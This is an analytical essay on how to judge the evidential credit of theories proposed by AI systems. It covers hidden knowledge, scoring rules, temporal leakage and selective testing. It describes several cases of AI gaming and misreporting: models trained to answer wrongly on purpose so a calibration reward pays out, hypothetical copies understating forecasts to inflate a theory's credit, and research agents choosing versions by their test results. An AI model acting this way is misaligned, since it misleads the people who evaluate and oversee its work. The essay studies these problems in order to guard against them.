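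Knowledge may affect a model's answers even when the model denies having it. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models played survey respondents who had never heard of certain obscure products and organisations. The simulated respondents denied knowing the real items in all 96 questions put to each of two models. But on a seven-point scale, they rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher than invented ones with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. Some of that difference may come from the sound of the names, since the matching was imperfect. Even so, an AI's assurance that it has ignored the sunspot theory is weak evidence that it has.

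### Asking a separate copy

A better method is to start a new conversation with the same model and ask how likely the result is, without mentioning the theory. If the AI thought of the sunspot theory during an earlier conversation, the new copy can't see that conversation, so it doesn't have to try to ignore the theory.

Copies of the same model can give different forecasts. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. One copy's forecast is therefore noisy, and a judge should ask many copies and look at the spread. The spread hardly matters for a safe prediction, because forecasts between 0.85 and 0.97 all imply less than a quarter of a bit of credit. It matters more for a risky one,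 because forecasts between 0.05 and 0.3 imply from 4.3 bits down to 1.7.

The copy also needs all the evidence the theorist had. A copy that has never seen the catch records will find the three collapses as surprising as the ecologist does, and the judge still won't know whether the theorist could have expected them from the records without the theory. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a working program that made this mistake. The program searched data for hypotheses and rewarded those whose test results most changed a language model's own belief, but it measured the model's prior belief each time without showing the model what earlier tests had found.

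Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how much surprise this creates by mistake. They showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings, then asked for its prior belief again. This removed 53.5 per cent of the surprises but introduced some new ones, for a net fall of 37.5 per cent. In a smaller sample, human experts judged that earlier findings were informative about 13 of 44 supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

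The judge has to choose carefully what to give the copy, because the theorist's notes may reveal the theory, for example by describing a port as "consistent with the seven-year lag". The raw records are safer, but even they may hint at the theory if the theorist chose which ones to keep. The judge could instead give the copy everything the theorist had access to, but the question would then be longer and take more compute.

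### Looking behind the answer

A judge who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers before it writes one can check directly for recall. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave the model Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They used the combined probability of "up" and "down" to measure the model's confidence that it remembered the outcome. In July 2020 the American government announced a loan to Kodak to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the shares rose by about 318 per cent the next day. Given only the name, symbol and date, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. On average, the measure fell almost to zero for dates after the model's training data ended.

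An ecologist could ask a similar question about each port and year. A confident "collapsed" would mean the AI probably recalled the result, or thought it did. An answer of "unknown" would be less informative, because the AI might still expect a collapse from what it knows about currents and overfishing. The method detects only remembered outcomes, but to apply the credit rule the ecologist has to know everything the AI expected for any reason other than the theory.

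Researchers with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, can look for knowledge that never reaches the output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether an answer was correct. They measured knowledge by how often a method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. The classifier found 40 per cent more knowledge on average than the best method that used only answer probabilities, though the figure was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. On 9 per cent of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

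These results suggest that a forecast taken from a model's output can be too low even when the model is not hiding anything. They don't give the judge a corrected forecast, because ranking answers correctly is different from assigning them accurate probabilities. The researchers also trained the classifier on correct answers, so some of the knowledge may have come from the training. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses classifiers calibrated to give probabilities, but the probability that counts as belief still depends on the model, the subject and the classifier. For the sardines, someone would also have to train the classifier on ports whose history the judge already knows, and it might not work as well on the rest.

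### How rewarding surprise spoils an honest forecast

All these methods measure what a model expects if it has no reason to hide it. The credit rule supplies a reason, because a lower forecast earns the theory more credit. Without that motive, a judge can make honesty the best policy with a proper scoring rule, which pays forecasters so that they maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. One example is the logarithmic score. A forecaster who reports q receives log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it does not. For someone who believes the probability is p, the expected score is:

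p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The expected score is highest when the AI reports the probability it believes (q = p). If it believes 0.95, its expected score in bits is −0.29 for reporting 0.95, −0.35 for reporting 0.99, and −1 for reporting 0.5.

Now suppose, purely as an illustration, that the AI also earns a bonus for surprise. If the result occurs, it receives an extra w times −log q, where w says how much the bonus matters compared with the score. The bonus cancels part of the first term:

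(1 − w) p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

For w below 1, the best report is now:

q = (1 − w)p / ((1 − w)p + 1 − p)

The AI does best to report its true odds multiplied by 1 − w. For example, a belief of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, so if w is 0.9, the best report is odds of 1.9 to 1, or a probability of 0.655.

| Weight on surprise (w) | Best report if the AI believes 0.95 | Credit to a theory that made the result certain |
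|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.07 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.14 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.655 | 0.61 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.160 | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 0 | unlimited |

A small bonus for surprise distorts the AI's forecast only a little, but once the AI is rewarded as much for surprise as for accuracy, its forecast is useless. The formula is a case of a general result that Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). If the weight on a proper score depends on the outcome, the best report is proportional to the forecaster's belief multiplied by those weights. Here the weight is 1 − w if the result occurs and 1 if it does not.

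People respond to such incentives. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) studied forecasts of events that might happen at any time. If forecasters receive their score as soon as the event happens, and prefer rewards sooner, an early event counts for more, so they do best by overstating the chance of one. Data from a forecasting tournament gave strong evidence that forecasters shift their predictions in this way.

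Just telling a language model how it will be scored may have little effect. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 that they would judge probabilities by squared error, which is also a proper rule, the models' answers changed no more than they did between repeated runs of the same prompt. Training a model on the score, by contrast, changes the model itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes using proper scoring rules to train models to state their confidence.

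*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how such training can go wrong when a model controls both an answer and the confidence it states. Suppose the only reward is the negative of the squared error in the stated confidence. A model that has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and states 60 per cent, has an expected reward of −0.24. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of zero, it gets a perfect score of 0. In the paper's experiments, some models trained on flawed schemes learned to do this on selected questions, while well-designed schemes resisted it. Adding one point for each correct answer fixes this example, because the honest attempt then has an expected reward of 0.36. A theorist who chooses both the predictions and the forecasts has similar control, and the credit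 rule has a similar loophole.

In principle, the judge could correct for the AI's interest. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, shows that an extra payment can offset an expert's interest in what a decision-maker does with the forecast, if the decision-maker knows exactly what that interest is. In the illustration, a judge who knew that w was 0.9 could divide the reported odds of 1.9 by 0.1 and recover 19 to 1. But nobody can tell what w is for an AI whose interest in its own theories is a by-product of training. Even a forecaster with no stake in the theory may misreport if it dislikes risk and the scoring rule was designed for one that doesn't. In an example in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), reporting 0.5 guarantees a payment of 75, which a cautious forecaster may prefer to a gamble with a higher average payment.

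### Copies with no stake in the theory

The obvious remedy is to have one copy of the AI propose the theory and other copies, which never see it, make the forecasts. The forecasting copies are rewarded only by a proper scoring rule, so w is zero for them.

This works only if the separation extends to training. If a developer rewards the model that both copies run on according to the theory's credit, low forecasts will increase the reward, and the model may learn to make them. The developer could prevent this by taking the forecasts from a version saved before that training began. But that version might know less than the theorist, and its forecasts would then again make safe predictions look risky.

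Copies might also coordinate without exchanging messages. If the model is disposed to help its own theories, a copy that receives an odd question about sardines in 1911 could guess that another copy has a theory about them, and that a low forecast would help. Smolin and Wilder found that copies tend to share beliefs, but they did not study whether copies pursue shared aims, so this kind of coordination is still hypothetical. If it went unnoticed, it could greatly inflate a theory's credit. Suppose the forecasting copies believe each of 20 results has a probability of 0.95 but report 0.3, and all 20 occur. Honest forecasts would have given the theory 1.5 bits of credit, a Bayes factor of about 2.8. The understated forecasts give it 34.7 bits, a factor of about 29 billion.

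The judge cannot detect dishonest forecasts by checking their calibration on the theory's own predictions. If results forecast at 0.3 all occur, the copies may have been dishonest, but the same results would occur if the copies were honest and the theory was true.

To tell them apart, the judge can mix in many questions that the theory doesn't bear on, such as herring catches at the same ports. A copy that doesn't know which questions matter has to understate its confidence on all of them to be sure of helping. Its herring forecasts will then be too cautious, which a theory about sardines can't explain. The judge should also avoid revealing which outcome the theory predicts, for example by asking about the whole range of possible catches. These measures give only partial protection, because a copy that knows theorists prefer safe predictions can guess that the theory predicts whatever the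 copy itself expects, and a question about an obscure port may be easy to recognise as one that matters.

The judge can also ask for decisions as well as probabilities. If a copy gives a collapse a probability of 0.3 but would insure a fishing fleet as though the collapse were nearly certain, its answers are inconsistent. However, Yamin and colleagues warn that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport and still pass their tests. A judge can trust a high forecast more than a low one, because an AI that wants people to believe its theory has no reason to exaggerate how predictable the results were without it.

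### When the AI already believes a true theory

There is a deeper problem even if the AI is perfectly honest. Suppose the sunspot theory is true and the AI has good reason to believe it. Then the AI expects the theory's consequences to hold, and so will any copy that has the same evidence and draws the same conclusion. None of the theory's predictions seems risky to the AI, so the theory gets little credit for them.

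Suppose the theory makes a collapse certain, and the collapse would have a probability of 0.1 if the theory were false. The correct credit is 3.3 bits. The next table shows what the rule awards if the judge uses a copy's overall forecast instead:

| Copy's belief in the theory | Overall forecast of the collapse | Credit if it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 3.2 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.86 bits |
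| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.14 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.991 | 0.01 bits |

The better the AI's reasons for believing the theory, the less credit the theory gets for being right. This is harmless if the judge remembers that low credit is not evidence against a theory and asks the AI for its reasons, but it does harm if someone uses the credit to rank theories or reward the AI. Suppose that a failed theory earns nothing, and that the AI can offer either a theory it believes at 0.9 or one it believes at 0.1, each with a consequence like the one in the table. The first will probably succeed but earn little, so its expected credit is 0.12 bits. The second has an overall forecast of 0.19 and an expected credit of 0.46 bits, so the AI would do better to offer the theory it thinks is probably false. If credit were calculated from the correct forecast of 0.1 in both cases, the expected credits would be 3.0 and 0.6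 bits, and the AI would do better to offer the theory it believes.

The judge could try to calculate the correct forecast from the AI's other answers. If b is the AI's belief in the theory and m its overall forecast, the probability of the result if the theory is false is (m − b) / (1 − b). With b at 0.9 and m at 0.91, this gives 0.1. Changing m to 0.92 would give 0.2, and changing it to 0.90 would give zero. No current method of getting a model's forecast is accurate to one percentage point. The judge can instead ask directly how likely the collapse would be if sunspots had no effect on sardines. That avoids the arithmetic, but it relies on the AI's ability to reason from an assumption it rejects.

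### Howson's counterfactual probabilities

This is related to the problem of old evidence, which Columbus's eclipse also raised. For someone who already knows the evidence e, p(e) is 1, so p(h | e) equals p(h) for any hypothesis h. Howson's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, is to use the probabilities p* that the person would have without knowing e, since p*(h | e) can still be greater than p*(h).

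Howson's calculation removes knowledge of a fact. An AI that expects a collapse because it believes the sunspot theory may not know the fact, so the judge has to remove the AI's belief in the theory instead. This could mean having the AI assume that the theory is false or imagine that it had never thought of the theory, and the two can give very different forecasts.

Suppose a physicist today is asked whether starlight will bend at the next solar eclipse by the amount Einstein predicted. Even assuming that general relativity is false, the physicist should say yes, because astronomers have measured the bending many times and any replacement theory would have to agree with those measurements. If the physicist instead imagines that neither the theory nor the measurements exist, the forecast should come from classical physics, which gives at most about half that bending. The first forecast is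 right for judging how much one more eclipse would add to what we know now. To judge how much all the eclipses together support the theory, we need the second, which shows how risky the prediction was when Eddington's expedition tested it in 1919.

A judge who is testing a new prediction usually needs a forecast that leaves out the theory but keeps the evidence that led the AI to it. If sunspots have no effect on sardines, something else must explain that evidence, and the AI's forecast will depend on which alternatives it considers. An AI that can think only of chance will give the next collapse a low probability, while one that thinks of ocean currents may give it a high one. The judge should therefore ask the AI to name the alternatives and give a forecast under each.

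Whether the second kind of forecast is well defined for a trained model depends on where the theory came from. If the AI thought of the theory during a conversation, a copy with the same evidence but not the conversation is a real system that the judge can question. The only complication is that the copy may think of the same theory while answering. The judge can look for signs of this in its reasoning, but Li, Wang and colleagues found clean reasoning alongside leaked knowledge, which is a reason not to rely on this check.

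If the theory was in the training data, there is no copy of the model without it. No one can simply subtract relativity from a model that learned physics from modern textbooks, because the theory influenced which measurements people made, how they described them and which other theories they took seriously, and the model learned from all of it. Asking what this model would have predicted without relativity is like asking what a modern physicist would believe if Einstein had never lived. Many answers are defensible, and the model gives us no way to tell which is right. A model trained only on text from before 1905 would give a definite answer, but it would be a different model.

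## Testing on results the AI cannot have seen

If a judge tests a theory on results the AI cannot have seen, the judge does not need to ask what the AI would have expected without seeing them. The ecologist could have the AI predict next year's sardine catches and then wait for the data. But a theory about what happens several years after a sunspot peak might need decades of new catches. Researchers who want to test an AI quickly use backtesting instead. They ask it to predict events that have already happened, using only what people knew before a chosen date. This fails if the AI learns about the outcomes from its training data or search results, a problem called temporal leakage.

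### How known results pass as predictions

The obvious precaution is to ask only about events after the model's training cut-off, the date when its training data are supposed to end. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and do not guarantee them. One version of GPT-4o, with an official cut-off of October 2023, answered that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When told that its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit. Developers also add later information after the main training, for example in the standing instructions that precede every conversation. A model's release date is a safer limit, because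 most developers do not alter a model after releasing it under a given version name.

Search tools can leak outcomes even with a date limit. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to the first nine months of that year. One result, supposedly from January, mentioned the prize. Correctly dated pages can leak too, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. Similarly, an AI searching old newspapers for a port might find articles from the year of its collapse at the top of the list.

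Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, measured how much a model gains from looking up the outcome. They asked GPT-5.4 for the dates of scientific advances published after its cut-off, and scored it on a scale where 1 means naming the exact month every time. Searching older material raised its score by 0.07. Unrestricted search raised it by a further 0.44.

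The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 asks an AI to imagine that it is 2021 and to say whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. The researcher can know the answer in 2025 only if it is "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. An AI that knows the date of the test can therefore deduce the answer without knowing that she died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10 per cent in another, had answers that could be deduced or were trivial to forecast for this reason.

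Questions that researchers generate from news reports have a related fault, because the choice of question can hint at the answer. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would ask unless it had happened. An ecologist who asks about a collapse at one small port in 1911 gives the AI a similar hint. She could avoid this by asking about every port in every year.

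### Testing whether memory improves the forecast

Gao and colleagues, whose test for recall gives a model only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, went on to check whether such memories affect forecasts that the model appears to base on other information. They had Llama-3.3-70B classify news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, and then fitted an equation that in simplified form is:

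next-day return = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall)

Recall is the model's confidence, on that test, that it remembers the day. If the model relies only on the headline, its forecast should be about equally accurate whether or not it remembers the day, and d should be close to zero. A positive d means the forecasts are more accurate when recall is stronger.

On average, a forecast one step more favourable was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher the next day. When recall was one standard deviation higher, this difference was 0.067 points larger, an increase of about 32 per cent. When the model predicted companies' investment spending from transcripts of their earnings calls, the corresponding increase was 12 per cent.

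Another possible explanation is that news about famous companies is easier both to remember and to interpret. Gao and colleagues answer that the effect disappears after the training cut-off. That supports their reading, but recall is close to zero for all those later dates, so it varies too little for the comparison to be very sensitive.

The ecologist could run the same check on the sunspot theory. If the theory succeeds mostly at the ports where the AI scores high for recall, its success is probably due partly to memory.

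### A leakage-adjusted score

A simpler check is to compare a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training cut-off. If it does much better on the earlier questions, it is assumed to have seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can wrongly indicate leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, and four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions in that set. A model's background knowledge goes out of date, so it has a legitimate advantage on events close to its cut-off. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate this advantage from leakage, however many questions the researchers ask.

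Their solution is to bring in a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes and whose knowledge goes out of date in the same way. For each model, the researchers calculate how much its average squared error rises between the questions before the first model's cut-off and those after it. Then:

leakage = rise for the model under test − rise for the second model

adjusted error = measured error before the cut-off + leakage

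Suppose the tested model's error rises from 0.15 to 0.20 and the second model's from 0.18 to 0.21. Ageing knowledge accounts for 0.03 of the first model's rise of 0.05, so leakage accounts for the other 0.02. The adjusted error is 0.17. If there is no suitable second model, researchers can look for a sudden jump in error at the cut-off, because memory of outcomes stops abruptly there while background knowledge should fade gradually.

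Zhang and Stadie tested these methods by causing leakage themselves. They trained two copies of a model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents were the same for both copies, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. The copies did equally well on questions for which they were given no documents. A single document stating the outcome reduced the error by about 0.01, and 64 reduced it by 0.063. For comparison, giving every event a probability of one half results in an error of 0.25. Only the copy trained on the outcomes showed a sudden jump at the right date.

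Leakage helps most with surprising results, which are the ones that impress a judge. In Zhang and Stadie's model, leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the outcome, which removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error. Suppose the AI would have given a collapse a probability of 0.1 without the leak, and a faint memory of the collapse moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.55. The squared error falls from 0.81 to about 0.20. If the leak-free forecast was 0.9, the same memory reduces the error only from 0.01 to 0.0025. In the experiment with 64 documents per question, the reduction was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest.

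Zhang and Stadie found a clear sign of leakage in only one publicly available model, GPT-5.5. Its advantage over forecasts that related models had made in real time fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cut-off. Five other models looked suspicious on the simple comparison, but none showed significant leakage when matched with a suitable second model. They may still have some leakage, because the method could reliably detect only leakage of about 0.05 to 0.10 or more.

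An adjusted score also corrects only an average. The ecologist could use it to judge how far to discount the AI's record as a whole, but not to identify which successes came from memory.

### Models trained on dated text

Researchers can avoid the problem by training a model only on text from before a chosen date. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) that a web archive had collected by the end of its year. To teach the models to follow instructions without introducing later knowledge, the researchers had a modern model write questions and answers from each year's documents, using only words found in the source document and common connecting words. The modern model still chose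 which facts to ask about, so later knowledge may have influenced the questions, as it can influence a search engine's rankings.

Yan and colleagues measured how much later data improve a forecast, using 61,290 headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024. In the fair test, a model trained on text up to the end of one year rated the next year's headlines. In the other test, the 2024 model rated all the headlines. The table shows how much higher the next day's return was, in hundredths of a percentage point, when a model's rating was one standard deviation more favourable. PIT is another series of models whose training text ends at different dates, each with 4 billion parameters.

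| Model | Without later data | With later data |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, trained to follow instructions | 28.3 | 33.0 |
| PIT, basic version | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| PIT, trained to follow instructions | 5.9 | 9.7 |

Removing the later data reduced predictive power by about 14 per cent for DatedGPT and by about 9 and 39 per cent for the two versions of PIT. Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 for DatedGPT, a separate measure of how well returns follow the part of the 2024 model's judgement that differs from the dated model's. Where the two models disagreed, the one with later data tended to be right.

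Dated models can lack knowledge of important discoveries. Physicists first detected gravitational waves in September 2015, so the 2013 and 2014 versions of DatedGPT cannot have been trained on reports of the detection. In *NoLBERT*, Kakhbod and Li (2025) trained a model only on text from 1976 to 1995, before astronomers announced in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. But neither model can do much science. NoLBERT has 109 million parameters and turns text into numbers for other programs to analyse. The DatedGPT models score about 23 per cent on a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

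A small dated model is therefore useful mainly when it succeeds. If it forecasts a result well, people could have predicted that result from earlier text, and a theorist with the same text took little risk. If it fails, the result may have been surprising, or the model may have been too weak to predict it. When Zhang and Stadie used the old model GPT-3.5-Turbo for comparison, their estimate of another model's leakage rose to 0.055. The weak model could not use recent background knowledge, so the stronger model's legitimate advantage looked like leakage. A judge who used a small model's forecasts to judge what a stronger AI expected would make a similar mistake and give the AI credit for safe predictions.

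The judge could also use a dated model as the less informed reader of a theory, knowing that the model had not seen the outcomes. But if the theory's author had seen them, they could still be hidden in the text.

### Checking theories against later papers

Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, had GPT-4.1 write 2,856 theories about AI and language processing, each typically containing one or two laws. For some theories, the model relied only on its training data, which ended in June 2024. For others, it also received up to 100 relevant papers, published as late as June 2025. The researchers asked for accurate theories half the time and novel ones the other half.

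They then compared the laws with papers from July to December 2025. A language model wrote roughly five predictions for each law and specified what a paper had to report to count as a test. For example, if a law implied that a technique improves machine translation, a paper had to give results with and without it. A search tool found papers that might be relevant, and a model judged whether each one supported a prediction, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. Precision is the average share of papers that supported a prediction, out of those that either supported or contradicted it.

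| | Accurate, from memory | Accurate, with papers | Novel, from memory | Novel, with papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Laws that at least one paper tested | 45% | 51% | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1's own belief in the laws | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Giving GPT-4.1 the papers made little difference to its precision when it aimed for accuracy, but improved it a lot when it aimed for novelty. The novelty result is less certain, because later papers tested only 34 of the novel laws the model wrote from memory. The supplied papers also gave the model an extra year of information, which may explain some of the improvement.

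This way of scoring rewards safe predictions. Precision measures how often a law's predictions succeed, but not how often they would have succeeded if the law were false. A law that restates what everyone in the field believes can score close to 1. Positive results are also more likely to be published, as Jansen and colleagues acknowledge, so published papers will seldom contradict a law predicting that a popular technique helps.

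The credit rule, which compares the theory's forecast with the AI's forecast without it, gives a different ranking. Suppose each law gave its predictions the probability with which they turned out to succeed. For accurate laws written with papers, that is 0.90. GPT-4.1's belief of 0.83 is not a theory-free forecast, because the model was assessing the law itself, but it can stand in for one here. The average credit is then:

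0.90 × log₂(0.90 / 0.83) + 0.10 × log₂(0.10 / 0.17) ≈ 0.03 bits

At that rate, it would take about 35 predictions to double the odds in favor of a law. Now suppose that, without seeing the novel laws, GPT-4.1 would have given their predictions a probability of only 0.3. With a success rate of 0.61, each prediction would provide about 0.30 bits of evidence, ten times as much, although the precision is much lower. The 0.3 is invented. To find the real figure, Jansen and colleagues would have had to ask a copy of the model about each prediction without showing it the law.

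### The co-scientist dispute

Researchers can also test an AI on a result they have not published. A team at Imperial College London did this with Google's AI co-scientist, a system in which several agents built on the Gemini model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues had discovered how cf-PICIs, mobile pieces of bacterial DNA that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread to so many species of bacteria. These pieces of DNA build their own protein shells but use the tails of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to get into new cells. They can enter different species by using tails from different phages.

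The team chose this question because it already had the answer, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, write that the question took years to resolve experimentally. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with a variety of phage tails to widen their host range. The technology site BGR reported that Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his data, and Google said it did not.

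The dispute is about a different paper, which the team published in 2023. A 2025 *New Scientist* article, reposted as Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, revealed that the system had been working with this paper. It reported that these elements steal phage tails to spread. At the time, the team thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but later discovered that they could also pick up tails floating outside the cell. The article concluded that the system "was fed everything it needed". Penadés agreed that everything had already been published "in different bits", and credited the system with putting them together.

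The co-scientist had a paper containing part of the hypothesis, but there is no sign that it had the unpublished result. The article suggests that it may have succeeded by overlooking the supposed limitation that had held the humans back. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) still write in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that the system reached the hypothesis "independently" and "with only minimal background information". "Independently" is fair if it means without the unpublished result, but "only minimal background information" is likely to mislead readers who do not know about the 2023 paper.

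The more likely the answer seemed to someone who had read the 2023 paper, the less impressive the prediction was. It would have been remarkable to a biologist who had never heard of tail-stealing, but a reader of the paper mainly had to drop one assumption. That step was not trivial, since the team had missed it for some time and other AI systems failed to find the answer even when given a relevant paper. Running the co-scientist many times with and without the 2023 paper would show how much the paper contributed.

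### Unseen results that the AI expects anyway

Keeping a result from the AI ensures that it cannot predict the result from memory, but does not make the prediction risky. The eclipse had not happened when Columbus announced it. Gravitational waves were still undetected in 2014, but general relativity had implied them for almost a century, and physicists were upgrading their detectors because they expected to find them. The AI might likewise use the sunspot theory to predict that sardine catches will collapse next year at a port where they have fallen for three years running. If it would have expected the collapse without the theory, a correct prediction gives the theory almost no support.

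How often AI systems can predict scientific results they have not seen depends on the kind of question. Wu and colleagues turned 4,760 scientific advances, published between January 2024 and March 2026, into a set of forecasting questions called CUSP. Some questions describe a problem and ask which of four approaches will solve it. On advances published after its training cut-off, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 53.0 per cent for the older GPT-4o and 25 per cent for guessing. A judge who thought all four approaches equally likely would give a theory 2 bits of credit for naming the right one. If GPT-5.4 would give that approach a probability of 0.79 without the theory, the theory should get about 0.34 bits.

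Memory probably contributed little to these scores, since GPT-5.4 scored only 3.8 percentage points higher on advances from before its cut-off. But if Zhang and Stadie are right, a small difference cannot prove that there was no leakage. The wording of the questions may also have raised the scores, because language models wrote them after the advances had been made. Wu and colleagues used another model to remove faulty questions, but human reviewers accepted only about 86 per cent of the multiple-choice questions that it passed.

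The models did much worse when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date. All six scored between 45 and 53 per cent, below the 57 per cent they would have scored by always answering "no". One question was whether a study would show that certain drugs strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 incorrectly predicted that this would not happen, partly because so specific a finding seemed unlikely to appear by the deadline. To answer such questions, a model has to predict whether anyone will do the work and publish it in time, as well as what they will find. The ecologist's question is easier in this respect, because ports record their catches every year whatever the result.

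A result that one AI cannot predict may still be predictable. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.5 per cent of yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI research, while people with the same background material correctly answered 73.0 per cent. However, many of the advances had been published before the people took part, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, they may have half-remembered others.

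Other studies suggest that models can predict a lot from general knowledge. GPT-4.1's "accurate" laws had a precision of 0.88 on papers published at least a year after its training data ended, even when it worked from memory alone. AI systems also outperformed human researchers on some of the prediction tasks set by Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues.

GPT-5.4 was also well calibrated on the questions about approaches, so its confidence was a fairly good guide to which of its answers were right. An AI with such calibration could offer only the consequences of its theory that it already expected, and build up a long record of correct predictions about results nobody had seen.

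## Taking the choice of tests away from the theorist

An AI can build up such a record only if it decides which consequences of its theory people test. Popper relied on scientists' sincerity to prevent this kind of selection. In an appendix he added to The Logic of Scientific Discovery, he wrote that anyone can easily select statistical evidence that favours a hypothesis. He had a formula for how well evidence corroborates a hypothesis, but he insisted that the result means nothing unless the evidence comes from "our sincere efforts to overthrow" the hypothesis. He admitted that "the requirement of sincerity cannot be formalized".

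Scientists can ask themselves whether they are sincerely testing their own theories, but a judge can't see into a theorist's mind, whether the theorist is a person or an AI. The judge therefore needs tests that work even if the theorist is insincere. The judge can demand a full record of the tests the theorist considered, pick the tests at random, or let an equally informed rival choose them.

### A full record

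The ecologist misjudged the three collapses because she did not know about the other 37 ports. She would have learned about them from a log of everything the AI derived, looked up and dropped. For this to work, the AI must be unable to edit the log, and the log must cover every conversation in which the AI worked on the theory. Otherwise the AI or its developer could run a hundred conversations and hand over only the log of the one that turned out best.

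In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied how much people can learn from such logs. They examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two programs that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, to make sure that neither program had been trained on it.

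In one experiment, each program had to choose four of 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The benchmarks had random names, but the programs could see the best score that earlier methods had supposedly achieved on each. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored the scores and took the first four benchmarks on the list in 82.4 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 preferred easy benchmarks, which made up 47.1 per cent of its choices when it could see the earlier scores and 18.0 per cent when it could not. Neither program picked benchmarks because its own method did well on them, but this is only mildly reassuring, since both chose before running any experiments that could have shown which benchmarks those were.

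Both programs did select once they had results to select from. They try several versions of a project, score them, and carry the best one forward. Researchers are supposed to choose between versions using training and validation data, and to look at the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five versions, ranked from best to worst, and swapped the test results so that the best version had the worst test result. A program that followed the rules would have made the same choice as before the swap.

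| Version chosen | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst | 0% | 49.0% |

This is very close to selective offering, although nobody designed the programs to deceive. A reader of the finished paper sees a good test result but can't tell that the program picked that version because of that result.

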